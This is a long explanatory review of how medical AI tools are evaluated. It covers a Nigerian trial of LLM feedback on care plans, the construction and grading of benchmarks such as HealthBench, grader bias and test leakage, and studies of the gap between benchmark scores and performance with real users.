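1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
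2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient afresh, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms.
5. The physician, who now had the test results, rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

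Every patient had one plan from before the LLM's advice and one from after it, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. The researchers randomised only the order in which the physician read the two plans. Because of a software error, physicians always read the original plan first during the early weeks. The researchers therefore used physicians' ratings only from the 491 visits after they fixed the error, and had ratings for 450 of them.

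The physician's ratings were one of four ways of judging the plans. The researchers also compared the plans with the physician's own plan and with the laboratory results. Finally, three academic physicians from Kano, who had not met the patients, reviewed the notes of 59 of them, with two reviewers for each patient.

| Judged by | Measure | Before advice | Change after advice, in percentage points (95% interval) |
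|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the patient | Plan contains an error | 64% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Match with the physician's own plan | Lacks a prescription the physician made | 66% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |
| Academic physicians reading notes | Plan contains an error | 63% | −15.8 (−24 to −7) |

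The health workers said the LLM had helped them to provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed the prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who saw the patients found slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions in the revised plans, but slightly more tests that were useless. They judged the original and revised plans equally harmful in 51% of cases, and their preferences in the rest were split almost evenly.

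The laboratory results allow a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion:

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with a positive result** | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Test ordered in the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Test ordered in the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Test ordered by the physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Patients with a negative result or no symptoms** | 560 | 339 | 400 |
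| Test ordered in the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Test ordered in the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Test ordered by the physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Across the three conditions, the revised plans would have detected 20 of the 79 cases, compared with 19 for the original plans. The revised plans lost one malaria case through a human mistake. The LLM had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The extra urine tests may still have been worthwhile, since they cost only about 50 cents each.

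The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones.

### How notes can improve when care does not

A reviewer who has only the notes can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, but can't see what the health worker forgot to ask. Suppose a man has stomach pain because he takes painkillers every day, but nobody asks him about medicines. The health worker diagnoses gastritis and prescribes an antacid, then adds diet advice, warning signs and a follow-up visit to the plan after getting advice from an LLM. The revised plan reads much better, but the man keeps taking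 the painkillers. A physician who asked about them would mark both plans as wrong.

An LLM that comments on notes works from the same incomplete record as the reviewer, so it is well placed to fix the faults a reviewer would notice, as may have happened in Kenya. To test how much the missing information mattered, Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved a little, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so missing information explains only part of the disagreement.

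High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians. The researchers had instructed the LLM to treat it as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but the LLM's advice still led health workers to change their plans for these patients. The academic physicians gave more credit for this than the physicians who had seen the patients. Those physicians may have doubted that a patient who came about a sore knee would keep taking blood pressure tablets, or the academics may have understood the long-term risk better. Drugs that lower blood pressure prevent strokes, so the academics have a good case for patients who would keep taking them, but only following the patients could show how many would.

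The contrast is also less certain than it appears. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, or the two plans as very different, so these plans had unusual room for improvement. When the physicians who saw the patients rated the plans for the same 59, they found errors in 93% of the original plans and only 3.6 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. In a rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3.6 and 15.8 points about 6% of the time.

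Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to rate the harm from all 450 pairs of plans, and the ratings also showed no significant improvement. So a review based on notes does not always favour the assisted plan, and the academics might have rated the assisted plans less highly if they had reviewed a random sample of patients.

### What the Nigerian study cannot settle

The study has no patient outcomes because the health workers never treated anyone in it. They also knew researchers were watching, and no patient was pressing them for a particular drug. In 77% of visits, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, which means many cases were harder than those they usually manage alone. The LLM was o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, according to the study's registry entry, Abaluck (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*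 Models have improved a lot since then.

The physicians who saw the patients are an imperfect standard too. They judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so a health worker who was right where the physician was wrong would have been rated lower. Their own plans included a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. When they guessed which plan the LLM had influenced, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed was LLM-assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

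Physicians also disagree with one another. On the 0-to-1 scale used for the Kenyan ratings, agreement among the physician who saw the patient and the two academics was only 0.06 and 0.03 on whether a plan would cause short-term harm, and about 0.3 on long-term harm. With agreement this low, one expert's rating of a single plan is weak evidence of whether it would cause harm. McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard for judging what a model writes, but acknowledge that reviewers may not reach consensus.

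Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about ratings based on notes alone. In Penda's earlier study, reviewers found about 7 percentage points fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, from a starting level of about 57%. The physicians who saw the Nigerian patients found a similar starting level, but the interval around their result excludes an improvement that large. The Kenyan improvement may well be real, because the tools, staff and definitions of error were different and Penda had coached its clinicians. A future study could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients to show how much of such an improvement appears only in the notes.

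### When a process measure is good enough

A process measure can replace the outcome if trials have already shown that the treatment works and the tool gets it to more of the patients who need it. The stroke reminders meet this standard as long as the extra patients take the drug and benefit as much as those in the original trials. A hospital could then reasonably install the software after a trial with a few hundred patients. It could estimate the benefit by multiplying the rise in treatment (15%) by the drug's known effect (2 percentage points), which gives three strokes prevented per 1,000 patients.

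The measure also has to include patients who don't need the treatment. A sepsis alert might lead staff to give antibiotics sooner to patients with sepsis, which is probably good, but counting only those patients would miss the antibiotics given to patients without sepsis. If staff treated everyone whom the first version of Epic's model flagged at the University of Michigan, about seven in eight would get antibiotics for sepsis that they didn't go on to have.

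Measures such as the number of suggestions accepted, tests ordered or form fields completed can't replace patient outcomes, because they don't show whether patients received a proven treatment.

Another weakness of counting errors is that some matter far more than others. Abaluck and colleagues asked physicians to estimate how much healthy time a patient would lose under each plan, using a scale based on published research. On this scale, a child loses about 5 hours of healthy life from an unnecessary antibiotic and about 11 weeks from untreated malaria. A tool that prevented 100 unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions but caused one missed case of malaria would reduce errors by 99, yet the children would lose about eight more weeks of healthy life overall. However, the scale's figure for antibiotics leaves out the harm that drug resistance does to other people.

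Weighting errors in this way brings the measure closer to what patients care about but makes it much less precise, because a few very serious errors account for most of the total. The LLM's advice reduced the estimated loss by an average of 147 hours per patient, with an interval from a reduction of 840 hours to an increase of 545 hours.

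## How medical benchmarks are built and scored

Abaluck and colleagues needed about four months to evaluate one version of one tool, and a physician had to re-examine every patient. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, so a developer can test every new version of a model on the same cases quickly and cheaply, without involving patients. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares 22 models on five benchmarks, reports an average cost per task of about 6 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 for Claude Fable 5.1.

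Benchmarks can also cover dangerous situations that rarely come up in clinics. A year-long trial might not include a single patient who asks a chatbot whether to double a dose of a blood thinner, but anyone can write that question into a test.

*InclusionMed* counts 388 candidate medical benchmarks released since May 2023, 370 of them in 2025 or 2026. Only 104 came with enough material for outsiders to rerun them.

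### Examination questions

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. MedQA uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the score is the share of right answers, so marking takes no judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 487 out of 500 (97.4%) in a 2026 comparison, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. A score that high leaves little room to measure improvement. *InclusionMed* drops three other tests of medical knowledge for this reason, as the best three of eight models all scored at least 85 out of 100 on them.

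According to Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, exams also often leave out talking to patients, writing notes and summarising research.

### Conversations marked against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, requires models to write answers instead of choosing them from a list. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation ends with a message that the model must answer.

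Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. For the questions used in that paper, the median list had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described things to avoid.

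The score for one answer is:

score = (points for every criterion met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of all the positive points available)

In an invented example, a man who takes warfarin writes that he forgot yesterday's tablet. The model's answer is that he should take today's tablet at the usual time, should not take two to catch up, and needn't tell his clinic because one missed dose is harmless.

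| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to take a double dose | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Says to take the next dose at the usual time | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Advises telling the clinic | +5 | No | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | No | 0 |
| Says a missed dose is harmless | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer scores 8 out of a possible 24 points, or 33%. Without the remark about harmlessness, it would have scored 14, or 58%. An answer that only told the man to take two tablets would score −8, or −33%.

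The benchmark score is the average across all conversations, with each counting equally. Descriptions differ on how to treat negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises them to zero before averaging, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a conversation score below zero. If a model scores 80% on one conversation and −40% on another, its average is 40% by the first method and 20% by the second. The second method seems better for medicine, because a dangerous answer should lower the average more than a useless one.

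An answer can also collect points simply by covering more ground. HealthBench Professional, a newer version, therefore adjusts scores for length.

### Who does the marking

HealthBench uses another language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader, because having physicians mark every answer from every model would make the benchmark much slower. GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on the same answers. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains. For the verdict "met", let *a* be the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician marked as met, and *b* the number that only one of them did:

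F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + b)

The same calculation gives an F1 for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose a physician marks 70 of 100 criteria as met. A grader that marks everything as met agrees with the physician 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A grader that agrees with the physician on 60 of the 70 met criteria and 20 of the other 30 has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

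Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another. The model can therefore substitute for a physician about as well as another physician could, although that is a modest standard because physicians disagree so often.

Random marking errors mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a consistent bias towards one writing style remains. A grader model could agree well with physicians on average and still give slightly higher scores to models whose writing resembles its own.

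Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, submitting 3,611 of the benchmark's questions over three days in September 2026. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Completeness was low partly because a search summary is not meant to be a full consultation, but the format is less of an excuse for errors. Where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made one.

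### Rising scores and harder tests

In 2025 OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the newer o3. By November 2026 the benchmark no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* tested eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and found that their HealthBench scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of no more than 4 points. On its overall index, which excludes HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 28.

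OpenAI's HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and hard conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

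Models have improved further since then. In November, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 56 in every specialty and type of skill that *InclusionMed* reports. The ten best models had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients, 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment, and 47.0 for medical calculations. The communication and calculation scores are each based on few cases, at most 34 across all five benchmarks.

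So the best models now write better answers than physicians do, judged by what other physicians think an answer should contain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported the same result using a second method: a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. OpenAI ran both tests, and neither involved treating patients.

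### Collections of tasks and real records

No single test covers all clinical work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of many medical tasks so that researchers can compare models across them. *Medmarks* (2026) is a newer collection of the same kind.

A collection of benchmarks has to combine its results, and the method can change the ranking. The *InclusionMed* index gives five benchmarks equal weight, which puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 49.1 and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 45.1. Two of the five test reasoning, and three test whether a model can complete a piece of work. Astra ranks first out of 22 on the reasoning tests and eighth on the others, so a hospital that wants a second opinion on diagnoses should use different scores from one that wants help with paperwork.

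*BRIDGE* (2025) uses text from real clinical practice instead of exam questions, and is unrelated to the trial design of the same name. It has 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. The *BRIDGE Leaderboard*, from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, listed 107 models by April 2026. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that even the strongest of 95 models evaluated were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday documentation.

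The correct answers in BRIDGE come from the original collections. People assigned some of them by reading the text, and others come from coded entries in the patient's record. Coded entries take little work to use, but they can be wrong or reflect billing, as with the cases Epic used to test its first sepsis model, so a model that reads the notes correctly may lose marks.

### Agents in a simulated record system

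An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using software as a person would. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gives agents 300 tasks in a simulated medical record system with 100 patients and over 700,000 entries. It concludes that the models of early 2025 were not yet highly reliable.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) uses longer tasks, drawn from real consultations and checked by a separate panel of physicians. An agent might have to find a patient's results, decide on a treatment, enter the order and write the note. Software checks whether the right order is in the record, and a grader marks the reasoning and the note. The 100 tasks contain 670 checkpoints, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

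In *InclusionMed*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate among the ten best models, at 62%, and the median was 50%. Together, the ten models failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14%. Each case has almost seven checkpoints, and missing one fails the whole case, so even a low failure rate per checkpoint causes many cases to fail. If failures were spread at random, the models would pass about 38% of cases. They passed 50% on average, which means that failures cluster in the harder cases. The models failed most often when entering orders or taking other actions (a median of 17.4% of those checkpoints) and least often when looking up data (4.9%).

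Administrative work is even harder for AI agents. CHI-Bench tests them on tasks such as getting an American insurer's approval for a treatment. The two best models completed 25.3% of its cases.

### One company's test, grader and model

Doctors can use a general model such as GPT or a tool made for medicine, and a dispute over which is better shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that doctors use to look up medical evidence. The general models scored higher, and GPT-5 scored highest.

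The *Peer Review File* (2026) for the version that *Nature Medicine* later published contains two serious objections. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the model that graded the answers, and one of the top-scoring models. OpenAI's models might have an advantage because the company had trained them towards the same idea of a good answer. The reviewer also raised test-set leakage, where a model has seen the test during training. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may well have been trained on their questions.

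Vishwanath and colleagues made two main changes. They replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies. They also collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had put to its private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The published results, from newer models, were:

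| | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The vote only partly addresses the first objection, because the three judges were also the three general models being compared. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by almost 9 points on HealthBench, but physicians rated Gemini slightly higher on the clinicians' questions. Some of GPT-5.2's lead on HealthBench may therefore come from the test itself.

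The gap between the general models and the specialised tools is better supported. It appears in all three tests, including one whose questions had never been public, and each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models higher. However, the clinicians' questions came from people who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, which may have favoured the general models. OpenEvidence got its lowest mark for clarity (2.84), so its writing was part of the problem. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

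Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. The researchers stood by their study and their disclosures. A later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general models. But OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who judged the answers, so doctors still lack a comparison by people both sides accept as neutral.

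Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI models grade both reasoning tests in *InclusionMed*, and two OpenAI models lead on them. In one test, models diagnose 312 difficult cases. The grader compares each answer with a known diagnosis, which leaves less room for style to affect the grade. The test is private, but its cases come from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so models may have been trained on the originals. Other benchmarks, such as *LiveMedBench* (2026), are designed to prevent such leakage.

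### What the questions leave out

A benchmark score measures performance only on the kinds of question in the benchmark. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 questions of the kind patients ask, taken from six public benchmarks including HealthBench. They used GPT-5.2 to label each question by patient, topic and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

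| Type of question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About children | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 1,037 | 5.5% |
| Includes laboratory results | 981 | 5.2% |
| About adults over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |
| Preventive care | 513 | 2.7% |
| Includes text copied from a medical record | 110 | 0.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.4% |
| Malaria | 39 | 0.2% |

By comparison, chronic disease is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, and preventive care for 23%. Visits are an imperfect comparison, since people may ask a chatbot about things they would never take to a doctor. The figure for older adults is also probably too low, because a question counted only if it indicated the person's age. Neither problem explains why malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, appears in only 39 questions.

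Rajkomar and colleagues say that these benchmarks can't show whether models do worse on the missing topics. They suggest that every benchmark should come with a description of its questions, just as a trial report describes its patients. The five benchmarks in *InclusionMed* also have gaps. None is mainly about helping patients, and 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country are set in the United States.

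Few of these benchmarks include rare, dangerous cases, although they could. Of the 73 questions that mention suicidal thoughts, 62 come from posts on a medical forum and only 9 from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes the chatbot conversations in HealthBench. Even if a model handled all 9 well, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 28% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

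## How well benchmark scores predict performance in use

A clinic choosing between two models will usually compare their benchmark scores. This makes sense if the model with the higher score also does better in use. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing benchmark scores with the results of many other studies, and by giving models to members of the public and recording the conclusions people reach.

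### Scores on one test and scores on another

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA, which uses licensing exam questions, matched the evaluations most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

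A second measure, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52. Ignoring ties, the model with the better MedQA score also did better in the other evaluation in about 76% of pairs (0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52).

Kim and Yoon call the other evaluations "real-world clinical performance", but none of them measured patient outcomes. Two-thirds were multiple-choice tests, and in the rest people rated the models' answers. Many used exam questions or quizzes, so the analysis partly compares one exam with another. The match with MedQA was weaker for tasks that look less like an exam:

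| Type of task | Tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Managing a patient's care overall | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

Scores on a school arithmetic benchmark had a correlation of 0.54 with the same evaluations, and scores on a programming benchmark had a correlation of 0.52. Five of the nine medical benchmarks had a higher correlation than the arithmetic benchmark, but by less than 0.05, and the other four had a lower one. The correlations therefore probably show mainly that some models are stronger at everything. Medical benchmark scores help a clinic avoid a weak model but not choose between two strong ones, especially now that the best models get nearly every MedQA question right.

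The figures are also rough. The average task compared fewer than four models, and with three models and no ties a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. When they hid some known scores and estimated those, the error averaged about 2 points, so the missing scores matter less than their number suggests.

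### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

GPT-4o was among the best models in Kim and Yoon's analysis, performing at about the level of doctors. It was also one of the three models that members of the public used in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), along with Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems people might face at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each. They were randomly assigned to use either one of the three models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. For each scenario, they chose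 one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 95% | About a third | About 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56% | About 43% | No significant difference |

In the first row, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the answers from people using the models named a relevant condition, the control group's figure would be about 47%. So people with a chatbot were clearly worse at identifying the problem than people without one, although the paper's summary says only that they were "no better".

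Choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's health, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to how often people did so. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The drop from the models alone to people using them was also smaller on this measure, about 13 percentage points instead of about 60, because the models were often wrong about the level of care even with all the facts.

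### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person described severe stomach pain but not its location or frequency, both of which pointed to gallstones.

The models made mistakes too. Some started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the person gave more details. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

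Two participants described the headache to GPT-4o in similar words. It told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The researchers treat the different answers as inconsistency, but the difference was partly justified. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started.

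Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often left it out of their final answer:

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | A relevant condition came up in the conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

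The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than random picks from the suggestions. The scoring also favoured long lists, because a list needed only one correct condition to count as correct. Copying down every suggestion would therefore have improved a participant's score without making them any clearer about what was wrong.

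The three models rank in a different order in each column. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to show whether the model that does best alone also does best with users. Still, Command R+ did worst alone and was the most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

Testing the models without real users would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people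 did. They also did well in different scenarios from the real people, though with only ten scenarios this comparison is imprecise.

### People with real symptoms, and newer models

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, objects that the participants were asking about made-up cases, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Someone who has a real headache knows what feels worst and can answer questions the written scenario doesn't cover. But pain and fear could make a real patient's description worse.

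The control group was acting too, so comparing the groups is fairer than looking at each group's percentages alone. Acting could still bias the comparison, because chatbot users have to describe symptoms well, while people reading the NHS website only have to recognise them.

OpenAI replied that it had retired the model in the study. It said its current models make far fewer mistakes and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions could prevent many of the failures in the transcripts. The control group would also do better today, since search engines now show AI summaries that were uncommon in 2024. A repeat experiment would need to compare current chatbots with current search engines.

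Later studies have tested AI on people's own symptoms, but they don't repeat this comparison. The largest is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, in which 13,917 users of the company's Fitbit app described their symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as with most chatbots. The other four made the chatbot gather more information before it gave its final list of possible diagnoses.

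These four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic one. When the chatbot asked the standard questions that doctors learn, its five suggestions included the right diagnosis 78% of the time. When it chose its own questions, the figure was 72%, which is not a significant difference. So a chatbot that conducts a proper interview can recover the information that Bean's participants left out.

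Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's lists, not what users concluded from them, so their study didn't test the step at which Bean's participants lost half of the correct suggestions. They knew the right answer only for the 1,228 people (about 9% of the total) who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions.

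Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports on a smaller study in which 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of dangerous chats could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group.

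Accuracy may also drop less between the software alone and people using it when those people are professionals. The skin disease software tested by Chanda and colleagues correctly answered 86% of the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew their test, and doctors using it were right 83% of the time. The doctors had the training to judge the software's answers, and they didn't have to describe anything because the questions were multiple-choice.

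### Splitting the gap into steps

The difference between a model's benchmark score and its performance in use is called the evaluation-deployment gap. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used Bean's data to estimate where it comes from. They changed one feature of the test at a time:

| What was scored | Named a relevant condition | Change |
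|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – |
| Model's answer to a single message in a participant's words | 83% | −12 points |
| Model's suggestions in a whole conversation | 64% | −19 points |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first two drops, 31 points in all, to task assumptions about how the test is posed, which researchers can check using conversations alone. They attribute the last 30 points to outcome assumptions about what people do with the answer. A benchmark made of better conversations could therefore close about half the gap, but researchers can study the other half only by observing people's decisions.

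In Bean's study, a conversation did worse than a single message, even though it gives the model more chances to get information about the problem. Longer conversations helped in Breda's study, possibly because Breda's chatbot led the interview, while Bean's participants mostly led theirs and often asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

### Why the order matters

The size of each step depends on which change comes first. Suppose the researchers had started by allowing a conversation while still giving the model all the doctors' information. With nothing missing, the score might have fallen only from 95% to 93%. Switching to participants' own words would then have accounted for the other 29 points:

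| Change | Participants' words first (Raman) | Conversation first (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own words | −12 | −29 |
| Conversation instead of one message | −19 | −2 |
| Both together | −31 | −31 |

A developer who saw only the first column would work on how the model handles long conversations, while one who saw only the second would work on helping people describe their symptoms. Both columns could correctly describe the same model, because the two problems make each other worse.

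The finding that task assumptions and human decisions each account for about half of the gap is partly a result of the order in which they are considered. Raman and colleagues point out that the task assumptions total 31 points whichever of the two assumptions comes first, but this holds only if human decisions come last. The researchers could instead have shown people the model's answers to the full scenarios and asked them to decide. If 80% had then named a relevant condition, human decisions would account for 15 points and the task assumptions for 46.

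The middle figure is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, ranging from 66% to 73% depending on the model. Using 69% instead of 64% would make the steps 26 and 35 points.

The last step, "human decisions", covers everything that happened between the conversation and the final answer, including the scoring rule that favoured longer lists. The points lost there do not show that users were to blame. Users were choosing from lists on which two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong, so a model that gave one well-explained answer might have lost far fewer points.

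The size of the gap also doesn't show whether a tool is useful. If people using a chatbot had named a relevant condition 60% of the time, the gap would still have been 35 points, but they would have done better than the control group's 47%. None of the participants was ill, so the 34% doesn't measure anyone's health. The calculation also leaves out the gap between what people decide and whether they recover. Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration and warn that its numbers may not apply elsewhere.

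### How the marking changes the score

The way a model has to give its answer can change its score. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from four cases, each presented in 16 versions. The model had to reply with one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this result.

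In a first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked newer models about a severe asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

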